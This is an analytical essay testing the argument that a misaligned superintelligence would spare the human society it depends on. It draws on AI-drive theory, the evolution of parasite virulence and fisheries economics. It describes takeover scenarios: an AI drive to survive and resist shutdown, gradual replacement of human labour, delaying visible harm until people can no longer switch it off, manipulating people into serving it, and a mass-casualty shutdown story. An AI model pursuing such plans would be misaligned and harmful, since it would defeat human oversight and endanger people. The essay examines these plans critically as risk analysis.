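# Would a superintelligent AI spare the society it depends on? The virus-and-host argument

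## The claim that an AI would not destroy the society it depends on

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds any human at reasoning, planning and prediction. The virus-and-host argument supposes that someone builds a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human good. Some writers hold that even this AI would limit the harm it does, because it depends on chips, electricity and repairs that people supply. They compare it to a virus, because a strain that kills every host it can reach dies out along with them.

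Critics reply that an AI's need for people protects them only while it lasts, that an AI could do enormous damage without cutting off its own supplies, and that rivalry, haste or a mistake could override its incentive to preserve society. Both sides can agree that today's AI needs people, but they disagree about which disasters that need would prevent, and for how long.

### The argument step by step

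In this argument, an AI depends on society to the extent that it needs things people supply, such as labour, chips, power and repair, to keep operating and growing.

1. The AI has goals that require it to keep existing.
2. Its existence needs things that people supply.
3. Severe harm to society would cut those things off.
4. The AI foresees this, or some process has shaped its behaviour as if it did.
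5. So the AI limits the harm it does.

Step 1 comes from people who warn about AI. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is self-protection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explained that an agent with a goal some way in the future can make success more likely if it still exists later, so it has a reason to keep existing even if it places no value on its own survival. The result is a survival drive, a tendency to avoid shutdown or replacement, either as an end in itself or because most goals require continued existence.

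Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. If he is right, a highly intelligent AI would not necessarily be kind. But the virus-and-host argument requires only that the AI be prudent, and greater intelligence makes prudence more likely.

The same premise also supports conclusions that count against the claim. Omohundro used the same sort of reasoning to derive a drive to acquire resources. An AI that has to survive to reach its goals has a reason to spare the staff of a power station, but it also has reasons to take the station away from anyone who might switch it off and to stop needing the staff. Uber, for example, depended on human drivers and spent years trying to build cars that did not need them.

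The survival premise is false for an AI whose goals end with its current task, since it gains nothing from surviving beyond that. Bostrom pointed out that software agents can duplicate themselves, so they need not care much about any particular copy, and that for such agents the continuity of their goals may be a key part of what survival means. An AI that expects its developers to retrain it next month to have different goals has little reason to protect its future. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the general thesis, asking what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to luck and another towards keeping one's present desires. These biases make such choices more likely across a large range of possible agents, but many individual agents could still accept shutdown.

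Step 2 stops being true once there is a self-sufficient AI, meaning a population of AI systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce itself if every human were gone. How far off that is depends on how much of mining, chipmaking and power supply still needs human hands. Even before then, the phrase "things that people supply" is weaker than it looks, because it includes things supplied by frightened or conscripted people.

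An AI could also harm people without cutting off its own supplies, which would defeat step 3. The people who run chip factories and power grids are a small part of humanity, so an AI could injure a great many others and still get the chips and electricity it needs. Stockpiles would also let it do without suppliers for a while. If it had spare parts for five years and a plan that took three, losing its suppliers would not affect it until after the plan was complete.

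Step 4 might fail because an AI could misjudge what it depends on. A clumsy system with partial control of a power grid could accidentally do fatal damage to itself and everyone else. If the premise rests on selection instead of foresight, it requires a long enough history of harmful variants dying out, which a single release of one powerful system does not provide.

The conclusion can be false even if every premise is true. An AI that loses something by damaging society will still damage it if it gains more than it loses. When many AI systems depend on the same society, each one that takes too much keeps all of its gain, while the others share the loss. None then has a reason to stop alone, even if all of them foresee the ruin.

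### Chosen, selected and imposed restraint

People who make this argument tend to run together several ways in which an AI could end up mild.

An agent shows chosen restraint when it refrains from harm because it foresees losing something it needs. For example, an AI might leave electrical engineers alone because it needs them to keep its servers running. Whether real systems would do this depends on their goals, how far ahead they plan, and whether sparing people would serve those goals better than harming them. Models of bargaining and tests of AI agents are relevant to these questions.

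Selected restraint is mildness that spreads without any foresight, because less harmful variants leave more copies. A self-copying program that crashes every computer it enters will spread less far than one nobody notices. A claim of selected restraint requires evidence that variants differ in how much harm they do, that copies inherit the difference, and that the more harmful variants leave fewer copies. Biologists study this as the evolution of virulence (the harm a parasite does to its host), and mildness is only one of the outcomes they find.

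Restraint can also be imposed from outside, when others detect harmful systems and punish, repair or remove them. For example, if a company withdraws a model that deleted customers' files, the models left in service are less harmful on average. This depends on people noticing the harm and still having the power to act on it.

A virus can't foresee the effects of killing its host, so any restraint it shows must come from natural selection. Nearly all the AI versions of the argument are about restraint that an agent chooses. Whether viruses become milder is therefore little evidence either way about whether a planning agent will spare the society it depends on.

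### Extinction, loss of control and survivable harm

"Destroying society" can mean at least three things. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent loss of human control, in which people survive but can never again correct or overrule the systems that run their world. The third is large-scale harm after which people still govern themselves, ranging from a ruined power grid to an engineered epidemic that kills millions.

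An AI's dependence on society gives it a stronger reason to avoid human extinction than lesser harms, because killing everyone would remove all its suppliers at once. Until the AI has its own machines to keep the power on, killing everyone would cut off its electricity, and once it has them, people are much less of a threat. This weakens the argument that an AI would kill people in self-defence, but it could still starve them as a side effect, for example by covering farmland with solar panels.

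An AI's dependence on people gives them almost no protection against losing control to it. An AI that needs people's labor has no comparable need for them to vote. Its dependence may even give it a motive to take control, because the people who supply its electricity can also withhold it. Dependence gives partial protection against harm that society could survive, since an AI would have reason to avoid damage that reached its own supply lines but much less reason to avoid damage elsewhere.

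### From Butler's letter to Stock's servants

The English writer Samuel Butler made the argument in 1863, under the pen name Cellarius, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that machines were evolving under human care and would in time become the superior race, and that man would be to them what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected them to treat people kindly, because humans look after the livestock they live off, and machines would similarly need humans to deliver their young, feed them, mend them when sick and bury their dead. To illustrate this dependence, Butler imagined that every animal in Great Britain except man had died while a catastrophe cut the country off from abroad. He thought the loss of human life would be fearful, and that machines would be as badly off or worse without mankind.

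Butler thought this protection would last only until machines could reproduce on their own. He noted that humans have an interest in helping them do so, and that machines already helped to make other machines. This oldest version of the argument already assumes that humans will lose control and live like well-kept horses. The prospect of kind treatment did not console Butler, who ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine.

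James Lovelock, the British scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis (that living things and their surroundings together regulate conditions on Earth), argued that machines would depend on us for climate rather than labour. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an essay adapted from his book *Novacene* (2019), he wrote that intelligent machines will need humans and the whole organic world to keep the planet cool, "initially at least", and that this shared need rules out war between humans and machines. Lovelock thought that neither could tolerate temperatures beyond about 50°C, according to *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019).

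Lovelock's argument gives the machines a need for plants and plankton more than for people. He defined his "cyborgs" as beings as self-sufficient as a living organism, so they would not need human technicians for long. In the *Science Focus* interview *James Lovelock*, he said that the human contribution is more intelligence than metabolism. But he also expected the machines to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people, which makes human intelligence an odd thing to rely on. He also did not expect the peace to last. As Powell recounts, the machines might cool the Earth with giant mirrors and later replace carbon-based life with silicon equivalents, until "organic Gaia will probably die" and the cyborgs feel no grief about it.

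In online debate, people usually put the argument more bluntly. They say that if AI systems exterminated humanity, the electricity would stop and they would die too, so only a suicidal AI would try. Since AI depends on humans, who can live without it, a rational AI would see that humans are in the stronger position. This is hard to fault as a description of the present, but its defenders struggle to say what would happen once robots can run the power stations. One reply is that a grown child does not murder its parents, but that is a hope about the AI's values and no longer an argument from its dependence on humans.

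*Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the most developed of the forum-style versions, tries to close this gap. It imagines an AI listing everything that keeps it alive: data centres, power and cooling water, the factories that make fans, memory chips and cables, the suppliers of those factories, and eventually a cobalt mine in the Congo and the social network of the people guarding it. The essay argues that because the list never ends, the AI can never be sure that a plan to replace humanity covers everything. It also cannot test the plan, and if the plan fails, the AI is gone for good. Caution is therefore useful for almost any goal, or in the essay's words, "humility is a convergent instrumental goal". Keeping humans happy is the low-risk policy, because unhappy humans might start a war that wrecks the chip industry.

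This argument improves on the blunt version, since uncertainty about hidden dependencies could protect people for some time after the AI appeared able to manage alone. It counts against replacing people suddenly. The essay recommends small steps over large ones, but small steps are also the safe way to replace people. An AI could automate one power plant, see what breaks, fix it, move on to a mine, and keep the human crews in reserve until they had gone years without being needed. An AI as careful as the one the essay describes might prefer this approach. It would also have to weigh the danger of provoking humans against the danger of leaving them able to switch it off, and the essay says little about the second danger.

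A related argument uses a parable set in 10,000 BC, in which some learned bees worry that the clever apes will one day wipe them out. They fail to foresee that humans will have a selfish reason to protect bees, because bees pollinate plants. By analogy, a powerful AI may find that people provide something hard to replace, or may keep them in case they turn out to be useful later. This is mutualism, a relationship in which each party is better off with the other, though defenders of the argument accept that it might look like domestication. Unlike the supply-chain versions of the argument, the parable allows for a benefit that nobody has thought of yet, but nobody can check whether such a benefit exists. Horses were useful to humans for thousands of years, but their numbers fell steeply once engines did the work more cheaply.

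*AI Needs Us?* proposes that humans would benefit an AI as a source of information. The essay draws on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. If a human life has no description much shorter than itself, an AI cannot replace people with a compact model of them. The essay also uses an example from chaos theory. Predicting the ninth collision on a billiard table requires including the gravity of a person standing next to it, and by the 56th collision every particle in the universe matters. On this view, an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would have to keep humans and observe them.

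Commenters objected that, by the same reasoning, the AI would compute digits of pi forever and could take human atoms to build the computers. The essay's author answered that a superintelligence would prefer more complex subjects, and pi does score low on the essay's measure, Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program generates it. But random noise scores highest on that measure, and nobody supposes that an AI would treasure it, so being hard to compress cannot be what makes something worth keeping. Another commenter noted that the AI might need real people only to calibrate its simulations, and would not need them afterward. This version of the argument also replaces survival with curiosity in the first premise. The AI would then have a reason to protect a supply of humans to observe, and a few thousand people in an enclosure might be enough.

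In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book on AI, the biophysicist Gregory Stock suggests that an AI of middling intelligence would see that people can serve it without knowing it. It would get them to build power plants, make chips, mine rare earths, install monitors everywhere and hand over control of their weapons, all while believing the idea was theirs. Stock jokes that humanity is already doing this, cheaply and with enthusiasm. He also thinks an AI has little reason to compete for the Earth, because it would do better in a cold vacuum than on a wet planet.

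Stock then describes how an AI could get rid of people if it tired of them, though he does not expect it to. The AI waits a hundred years while people hand over transport, trade, farming and factory work to it and to robots, and forget how to manage without them. Then it switches itself off everywhere at once. Within months 95 per cent of the population is dead, and after some years the AI turns itself back on and hunts down the rest. The timetable and the death toll are invented for the story, but the scenario shows a weakness in the claim that humans can live without AI and AI cannot live without humans. As machines take over more of the work each year, people can become less able to live without AI, and AI less dependent on people.

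### Growth that runs out of room

Some people who doubt AI catastrophe argue that the growth of AI will level off because of outside limits such as energy, heat, data and the speed of light. This claim is different from all of those above but easy to confuse with them. The usual model is the logistic curve, in which a population N grows at the rate rN(1 − N/K), where r is its growth rate with unlimited room and K is the largest population its surroundings can support. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows toward zero as N approaches K.

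This levelling off involves no restraint. Bacteria in a dish stop multiplying because they have eaten the food. An AI whose growth followed the same curve could level off well before it was able to harm anyone, or only after it had displaced every human, depending on the value of K. Levelling off might still matter indirectly if it left many AI systems of similar strength that could check one another. The systems would then be restrained by each other, but this would help people only if some of them had a reason to defend humans.

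## Do viruses and other parasites spare their hosts?

People who compare an AI to a virus usually draw on an old idea in biology, that parasites should become less harmful over time because a parasite that kills its host destroys its own home. Biologists call this the avirulence hypothesis, where virulence means the harm a parasite does to its host. It was the standard view until the 1980s, when a different account began to replace it.

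### From harmlessness to a trade-off

The American pathologist Theobald Smith developed an early form of the idea around 1900. He reasoned that selection works against very lethal strains, because a strain that kills its host quickly has less time to spread to another. According to *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases*, his theory was more complex than most retellings suggest. In the simpler version that became popular, every parasite eventually becomes harmless.

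Many parasites have had enough time to adapt to their hosts but still kill them. Ebert and Bull (2008) class malaria, tuberculosis and leprosy as established human diseases, well past the stage of adapting to a new host, and the first two still kill more than a million people a year. *Annual Recurrences of Viral Hemorrhagic Septicemia Epizootics in Age 0 Pacific Herring* describes a virus that has probably coexisted with Pacific herring for several centuries and still causes deadly outbreaks among the young fish.

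In 1982 the biologists Roy Anderson and Robert May explained how parasites could remain harmful to their hosts. Natural selection favours whichever variant spreads best, so harm can persist if it comes with something that helps the parasite spread. A virus that makes more copies of itself inside a host is more likely to infect the next host, but also more likely to kill the current one. This explanation is called the trade-off hypothesis because faster transmission comes with a shorter infection. *Virulence evolution and the trade-off hypothesis* (Alizon, Hurford and colleagues, 2009) reviewed two decades of work on it.

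In this account, harm to the host is a by-product. *Emerging pathogen evolution* compares it to the way people degrade their surroundings by using them, without meaning to.

### A worked example

Biologists measure a parasite's success by R0, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when every other host is still susceptible. In the simplest models

R0 = β / (μ + γ + v)

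where β is the rate at which one infected host infects others, μ is the rate at which hosts die of other causes, γ is the rate at which they recover, and v is virulence, the extra death rate from infection. The bottom of the fraction adds up all the ways an infection can end, so a larger v means a shorter infection.

If v could change without affecting anything else, the most successful parasite would have a v of zero, and Smith's followers would be right. Under the trade-off hypothesis, however, transmission (β) rises with v. Suppose β is proportional to v/(a + v), which climbs steeply at first and then levels off, and write m for the other losses, μ + γ. R0 is then proportional to v / ((a + v)(m + v)), which is highest when virulence v = √(am).

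With a = 0.1 and m = 0.4 per week, the best v is 0.2. Infection then kills v/(m + v) = 0.2/0.6, or one third, of infected hosts. The table compares this strain with three others, assuming that an infected host could cause at most three new infections a week.

| Virulence v (per week) | New infections per week | Average length of infection (weeks) | R0 | Share of infected hosts killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
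| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 67% |

The strain that kills a third of its hosts outcompetes the one that kills two thirds, as the virus-and-host argument would predict, but it also outcompetes the one that kills only one in nine, by the same margin. Selection removes strains that do either more or less harm than suits the parasite.

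The limit on virulence also depends on transmission (β) levelling off as virulence (v) rises. If β rose in strict proportion to v, R0 would keep rising with v, and the model would set no limit on lethality. Kennedy (2023), in *Death is overrated*, notes that biologists have seen transmission level off in some systems, but that a recent meta-analysis did not find this in general.

How one measures harm also matters. If m falls from 0.4 to 0.1, because hosts recover more slowly or live longer, the best v falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The parasite kills at half the rate, but the infection lasts so much longer that half of the infected hosts die of it instead of a third. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, warn that the share of patients who die can move in the opposite direction to the death rate used in the models.

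Direct measurements of the trade-off are scarce. Ebert and Bull, in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, criticised proposals to make diseases milder by reducing their transmission, and found no empirical evidence that this would work. Cressler and colleagues found surprisingly few demonstrations of the trade-off, partly because few experiments measure the rates in the formula. Some of the theory's predictions, especially those about how parasites travel between hosts, are better supported than its assumptions.

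### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The best-known evidence for parasites becoming milder comes from Australia. Myxoma virus causes a mostly harmless skin tumour in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit, but in European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which is usually fatal. Australian scientists released the virus in 1950 to see whether it could control the country's wild European rabbits, and within a few months it had killed tens if not hundreds of millions of them. The released strain killed 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within two years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly weaker strains that killed 90 to 99 per cent had become dominant.

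The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tracked the change by collecting virus from the field and testing it on laboratory rabbits. These were the same species as the wild rabbits but had no history of the disease, so the tests separated changes in the virus from changes in its host. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) give the resulting scale in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*.

| Grade | Average survival | Infected laboratory rabbits killed |
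|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 days or fewer | 99.5% |
| 2 | 14 to 16 days | 95 to 99% |
| 3A | 17 to 22 days | 90 to 95% |
| 3B | 23 to 29 days | 70 to 90% |
| 4 | 29 to 50 days | 50 to 70% |
| 5 | not determined | under 50% |

Grade 1 viruses soon became rare in the field, and grade 3 viruses dominated for about 30 years. Mosquitoes pick up the virus on their mouthparts as they probe an infected rabbit's skin, so it spreads best from a rabbit that stays alive for weeks with a lot of virus in its skin. Grade 1 viruses killed rabbits too early to spread well. The grade 5 virus in the transmission tests also spread poorly, probably because the rabbits' immune systems soon brought it under control.

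This is good evidence of restraint produced by selection, since a virus can't plan. But the restraint was small. The virus, which is the textbook example of a parasite becoming milder, went from killing nearly all infected laboratory rabbits to killing 70 to 95 per cent of them.

Much of the later improvement in rabbits' survival came from their growing resistance to the virus. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young wild rabbits each year and infected them with the same strain. Over seven yearly epidemics, the share that died fell from 90 per cent to 26 per cent. Because the strain had not changed, the fall came from inherited resistance, which spread as the more resistant rabbits survived to breed.

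As rabbits became more resistant, this favoured viruses that could overcome the resistance. Kerr and colleagues report that nearly 36 per cent of the field viruses tested in Britain in 1981 were grade 2, and the milder grade 4 had almost disappeared. Some Australian viruses from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the strain released in 1950. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, tested viruses collected between 2012 and 2015. In a first trial of five of these viruses, three killed every susceptible rabbit, while another was much weaker. The newer viruses often kill by making the immune system collapse, with bacteria invading the organs, so their grades are not directly comparable with Fenner's. Even so, the virus does not seem to have become steadily milder.

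European rabbits survived as a species, but before they recovered, the virus had reduced their numbers by an estimated 99 per cent in Britain and 90 to 95 per cent in France. If the same thing happened to a human society, the virus-and-host argument would have been right only about extinction.

### Chickens that survive the infection

If lethal strains are rare because they kill their hosts, then keeping the hosts alive should let those strains spread. Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, allows a test. The vaccines farmers have used since 1970 stop birds from dying of the disease, but vaccinated birds can still catch and spread the virus.

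*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) compared five strains of Marek's disease virus in chickens. Among unvaccinated birds, the two deadliest strains killed every bird within ten days, before the birds had shed much virus. The mildest strain killed 60 per cent over two months, and birds infected with it shed several orders of magnitude more virus in total. Vaccination reversed this ranking by keeping birds with the deadliest strains alive for weeks, during which they shed more virus than birds with the mildest strain.

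The researchers then housed infected chickens with healthy, unvaccinated companions. None of the companions caught either of the two deadliest strains when the infected birds were unvaccinated, but all of them caught the virus and died when the infected birds were vaccinated.

A third strain in the same experiment took six days longer than the other two to kill all of the unvaccinated birds, and in that time the birds shed about a hundred times as much virus. All of their companions became infected and died. So a strain could kill every unvaccinated host and still spread if it killed slightly more slowly.

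Farm strains of the virus became much more lethal during the twentieth century, but Read and colleagues point out that their experiment does not prove vaccines were the cause. The increase began before the first vaccine, and *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* attributes the early part to the crowded flocks of intensive farming. Meat chickens also live half as long as they used to, which gives a strain that kills slowly less time to spread. *Livestock disease resilience* describes experiments in which unvaccinated chickens were less likely to fall ill if they caught the virus from vaccinated birds, and concludes that direct evidence of vaccines increasing virulence is still lacking. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, question how far the theory extends to other vaccines, since it relied heavily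 on one form of trade-off.

The narrower result is enough here. The lethal strains failed to spread because early death reduced their transmission, and they spread once something else removed that disadvantage. A society that is good at repairing itself might similarly shield a harmful AI from the effects of the damage it causes. If engineers restore the power within an hour of every failure, an AI that causes failures has less to lose from them.

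### When a dead host costs little

Myxoma and Marek's disease are unusual because they kill such a large share of their hosts. Kennedy worked out how much parasites in general lose from host deaths and found that, for most human diseases, the loss is very small.

In the simple model, deaths reduce R0 by exactly the share of infected hosts that die. The strain in the worked example kills a third of its hosts, so its R0 is a third lower than it would be if it transmitted equally fast and killed nobody. An influenza virus that kills one person in a thousand loses only 0.1 per cent of its R0. Its death rate would have to rise at least tenfold to cancel a 1 per cent gain in transmission.

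Suppose a variant of a common cold virus infected others 1 per cent faster but killed about 1 per cent of the people who caught it, a death rate like that of COVID-19. If killing hosts were its only disadvantage, the variant would compete equally with the ordinary cold, and any slightly larger gain in transmission would let it take over. No cold virus has ever done this, so something other than the loss of hosts must be keeping colds mild.

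Kennedy suggests that the reason is detection. People who feel ill stay at home, and others avoid them. If people detect a fraction D of infections, and their reactions cut transmission from those infections by a fraction f, then R0 is multiplied by (1 − fD). A cold that keeps everyone it infects at home for one of its five infectious days loses a fifth of its transmission, as much as it would lose by killing a fifth of its hosts. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, people with flu-like symptoms had 75 per cent fewer contacts a day than usual. Healthy guppies also avoid infected ones, and the encounters that do take place last half as long.

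Few measurements exist so far, and nobody has directly tested whether detection causes parasites to evolve to be milder. If Kennedy is right, ordinary diseases stay mild because others notice the sick and avoid them. Much of the mildness that people credit to a parasite's dependence on its host would then be closer to restraint imposed from outside.

For AI, this would shift attention from what a harmful system needs to what people can see. But detection penalises only visible harm, so a parasite can escape the penalty by doing its damage late, after it has spread. People with HIV can pass it on for years before they feel seriously ill, and without treatment it kills nearly all of them.

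### Rivals, spores and other hosts

The worked example assumed one strain per host. When several strains share a host, a strain that uses the host's resources more slowly leaves more for the others. Biologists have described two ways this competition raises virulence.

In 1994 the biologists Bruce Levin and James Bull described what they called short-sighted evolution, in which variants within a single infection compete for the host's tissues and the winners may never leave that host. Poliovirus, for example, normally lives in the gut and spreads from there. When it invades the nervous system it can paralyse or kill its host. The virus can multiply in the spinal cord, but this gives it no extra route to other people.

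The other involves strains that arrive from outside. Also in 1994, Martin Nowak and Robert May modelled superinfection, in which a more virulent strain can take over a host that a milder strain already occupies. Selection then no longer favours the strain with the highest R0. In the worked example, a strain with v = 0.4 kills half of its hosts and has an R0 of 3.0, against 3.3 for the best strain. It would lose without superinfection, but if it can take over the milder strain's hosts, it can win and leave both hosts and parasites worse off.

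Experiments support this. Cressler and colleagues report that the most virulent strain of rodent malaria dominated mixed infections, and that water fleas carrying several strains of a bacterium suffered about as much as they would have from the worst strain alone. Theory predicts lower virulence when the strains sharing a host are close relatives, because a strain that exploits the host less leaves more resources for its kin. Among families of AI systems that compete for the same hardware, competition could likewise favor more harmful systems, or more restrained ones if the systems are closely related.

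A parasite that can survive outside its host might also lose less when the host dies. Smallpox virus, unlike cold viruses, can persist for a long time in the environment. A comparison of 16 human respiratory parasites found that those which last longer outside the body tend to kill a larger share of patients. But among 16 viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*, the more virulent ones survived less well outside their hosts. Models disagree about when the effect should appear, though most now predict it. For an AI, the nearest equivalent to surviving outside a host is having a stockpile of spare parts and fuel.

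The presence of another host species can also weaken selection for mildness. A Californian relative of the Australian myxoma virus causes a skin tumour in the local brush rabbit, and mosquitoes carry it from one brush rabbit to the next. When it infects European rabbits, it often kills them before the usual signs of myxomatosis develop. The virus persists in brush rabbits even if the European rabbits die, so nothing selects for mildness in European rabbits. Australia had no such second host, which is one reason the virus there had to adapt to the rabbits it was killing. An AI that could use robots for labour would similarly have an alternative to relying on humans.

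Theory also predicts that virulence will be higher early in an epidemic, when uninfected hosts are plentiful and a fast-spreading strain can easily find new ones. As predicted, in an experiment with a virus that infects bacteria, the more virulent of two strains dominated at first, and the milder one overtook it as uninfected bacteria became scarce. Mixing between hosts also favours virulence. Where hosts rarely move, a lethal strain kills those nearby and runs out of hosts to infect, but in a well-connected population it can keep spreading. Modern society is highly connected, and software can spread across it in hours.

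### Parasites and extinction

None of this shows that parasites usually exterminate their hosts. The simplest models predict that a parasite with only one host species will die out before its host does. If contacts become rarer as hosts become scarcer, R0 falls in proportion to host density. The best strain in the worked example starts with an R0 of 3.3, so it can no longer sustain itself once hosts have fallen below 30 per cent of their original density. The last hosts survive because the infection cannot reach them, though the strain may be as lethal as it was at the start.

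The ecologists Francisco de Castro and Benjamin Bolker reviewed the exceptions, in which parasites wipe out their hosts, in 2005. The causes cited most often in field studies were a small host population before the epidemic and a reservoir. A small population can die out by chance. A reservoir is another species or a part of the environment where the parasite persists while the endangered host declines. A parasite can also wipe out its host if transmission does not drop as hosts become rare, for instance because the survivors still seek one another out to mate.

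The amphibian chytrid fungus combines several of these conditions. It attacks the skin of frogs, toads and salamanders, infects hundreds of species, and persists in some that tolerate it well. Losing one host species therefore does it little harm while others remain. Kennedy cites a death rate of around 30 per cent or higher among infected frogs of one rainforest species. In 2019 a team led by the ecologist Ben Scheele linked the fungus to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, including 90 presumed extinct. Other biologists disputed the evidence for many of those cases, but few doubt that the fungus has wiped out some species.

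A parasite can also destroy itself even when it has no alternative host. The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams argued in 1966 that natural selection acts only on differences between current competitors, regardless of whether the outcome leads to extinction. Ebert and Bull apply this to parasites. A harsher strain that outcompetes a milder one today will replace it, even if both will be gone in a year as a result.

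### Partnerships that end

Parasites that pass from parent to offspring come closest to sparing their hosts, since they spread only if the host lives long enough to breed. The evidence fits this theory well. Among the nematode worms that live on fig wasps, the species that spread more between unrelated wasps do more harm, and experiments that made parasites rely more on transmission from parent to offspring produced milder parasites.

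Cressler and colleagues describe how some of these parasites switch between the two routes. While the host population is growing quickly, they travel mostly from parent to offspring. When its growth slows or reverses, they spread mostly to unrelated hosts, which is associated with greater harm. This precedent counts against the hope that dependence will protect a struggling society.

When a parasite's success depends closely enough on its host's, the relationship can become a mutualism, which benefits both. Mutualisms can last a very long time. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago, and nearly all complex cells still have them.

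Mutualisms also break down. In 2006, the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms reviewed how this happens. One partner may die out, become a parasite of the other, or go back to living without it. Many plant lineages that once depended on insects to carry their pollen, for example, now rely on the wind. The plants didn't have to become parasites of the insects for this to happen. Wind carried the pollen well enough, and plants that relied on it could save the energy needed to make nectar and showy flowers.

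Even the partnership with mitochondria has ended at least once. In 2016 the biologist Anna Karnkowska and her colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondria at all, although its ancestors did. It lives where there is little oxygen, so the usual way mitochondria produce energy is of no use to it, and it gets energy by other means. Mitochondria normally also help to assemble clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. The cell still needs these clusters, but it assembles them using genes that its ancestors acquired from bacteria. Once these genes had replaced the last essential function of mitochondria, the lineage could lose a partner that its ancestors had relied on for more than a billion years.

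People who expect mutualism between an AI and humanity can fairly point out that nearly all complex cells have kept their mitochondria. But the length of a partnership is a weaker guide to its safety than whether a substitute that needs fewer resources is available, and engineers are working hard to build substitutes for human labour.

### How well the comparison fits

The largest difference between a virus and a global AI is that a virus has many hosts and a global AI would have only one. Lethal myxoma strains declined because there were millions of rabbits. Rabbits that died later passed on more virus than those that died early, so over many infections the strains that killed more slowly took over. Selection could favor these strains only after both fast and slow strains had infected many rabbits, and most of the rabbits died in the process.

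There is only one global society. If an AI destroys it, gentler AIs that depend on the same power stations will fail too, and no second society will remain in which a gentler AI could prosper. Kerr and colleagues describe a small version of this among rabbits. In a single locality, a highly lethal virus could exclude milder ones by arriving first and killing the rabbits they would have needed.

A defender of the comparison could answer that society contains many smaller hosts, such as companies, cities and individual computers, which can fail one at a time. AI systems that ruin their users should then lose ground to those that do not. This is plausible, but such selection would only discourage harm to the particular company that runs the system. An AI that enriched its owner while damaging everyone else would do very well, just as the Californian virus does well in brush rabbits regardless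 of how it affects European rabbits.

A second difficulty is time. The first modest reduction in myxoma's lethality took up to two years, and the virus killed an enormous number of rabbits before then. A society facing a dangerous AI might not survive early losses like these.

An AI could differ from a virus most in its foresight, which can favour either side of the argument. An agent that plans ahead could see a collapse coming and hold back, even with only one host and no earlier failures to learn from. It would then avoid the trap that Williams described, so restraint by choice could be much stronger than any that selection has produced in viruses. Competition might still undo that restraint if the agent expected a rival to take whatever it left.

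The same ability lets an agent look for ways to avoid the consequences that limit how much parasites harm their hosts. It could build up reserves before doing any damage or, like *Monocercomonoides*, acquire a substitute for what its partner supplies. A virus does such things only if a chance mutation spreads. An AI could also work out which harms people would notice and delay those until people could no longer switch it off.

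## When it pays to preserve what one exploits

A virus cannot plan, so we can't tell from parasites whether an agent that can plan would hold back. Economists have studied nearly the same question about fisheries since the 1950s. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, the mathematician Colin Clark (1973) showed that even an owner who knows that catching too many fish this year will leave fewer next year may do better by catching them all.

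### A fishery with one owner

Before Clark, economists mostly blamed overfishing on shared access, because a captain who leaves a fish in the open sea usually leaves it for someone else. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, recount that a 1962 study of Pacific halibut concluded from this that a single private owner, however impatient, would never let the stock fall below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch.

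Clark treated a fish left in the sea as an investment whose return is the extra fish it adds to the stock's growth. Suppose a stock of x fish grows logistically, by rx(1 − x/K) a year, where r is the growth rate and K is the carrying capacity. One more fish then adds r(1 − 2x/K) to yearly growth, which is close to r when fish are few and zero when the stock is half of K.

The owner compares this return with a discount rate d, which is what the money from selling the fish would earn elsewhere. If catching fish costs nothing, the owner keeps fishing until the two are equal, which happens at

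x = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

With r = 5% and d = 3%, the best stock is a fifth of K. If d rises to 5%, the best stock is zero, because even when the fish are few and uncrowded, their numbers grow no faster than money in the bank.

Catching fish costs money, usually more as they become scarce, so leaving a fish in the sea also makes later catches cheaper. The table includes this effect, assuming that the cost of catching a fish is inversely proportional to the stock and that fishing stops being profitable once the stock falls to a tenth of K. As before, r is 5 per cent.

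| Discount rate | Best stock if catching is free | Best stock if scarce fish cost more to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% of K | 55% of K |
| 3% | 20% of K | 34% of K |
| 5% | 0 | 25% of K |
| 10% | 0 | 16% of K |

In the right-hand column, extinction never pays because the last tenth of the fish would cost more to catch than they would sell for. Clark found that extinction is the most profitable plan if the price exceeds the cost of catching even the last fish and the discount rate d is more than twice r. The threshold is twice r because, when even the last fish is worth catching, lower catching costs can add at most another r to the return on leaving it. If d is between r and 2r, whether extinction is the most profitable plan depends on how steeply costs rise as fish become scarcer.

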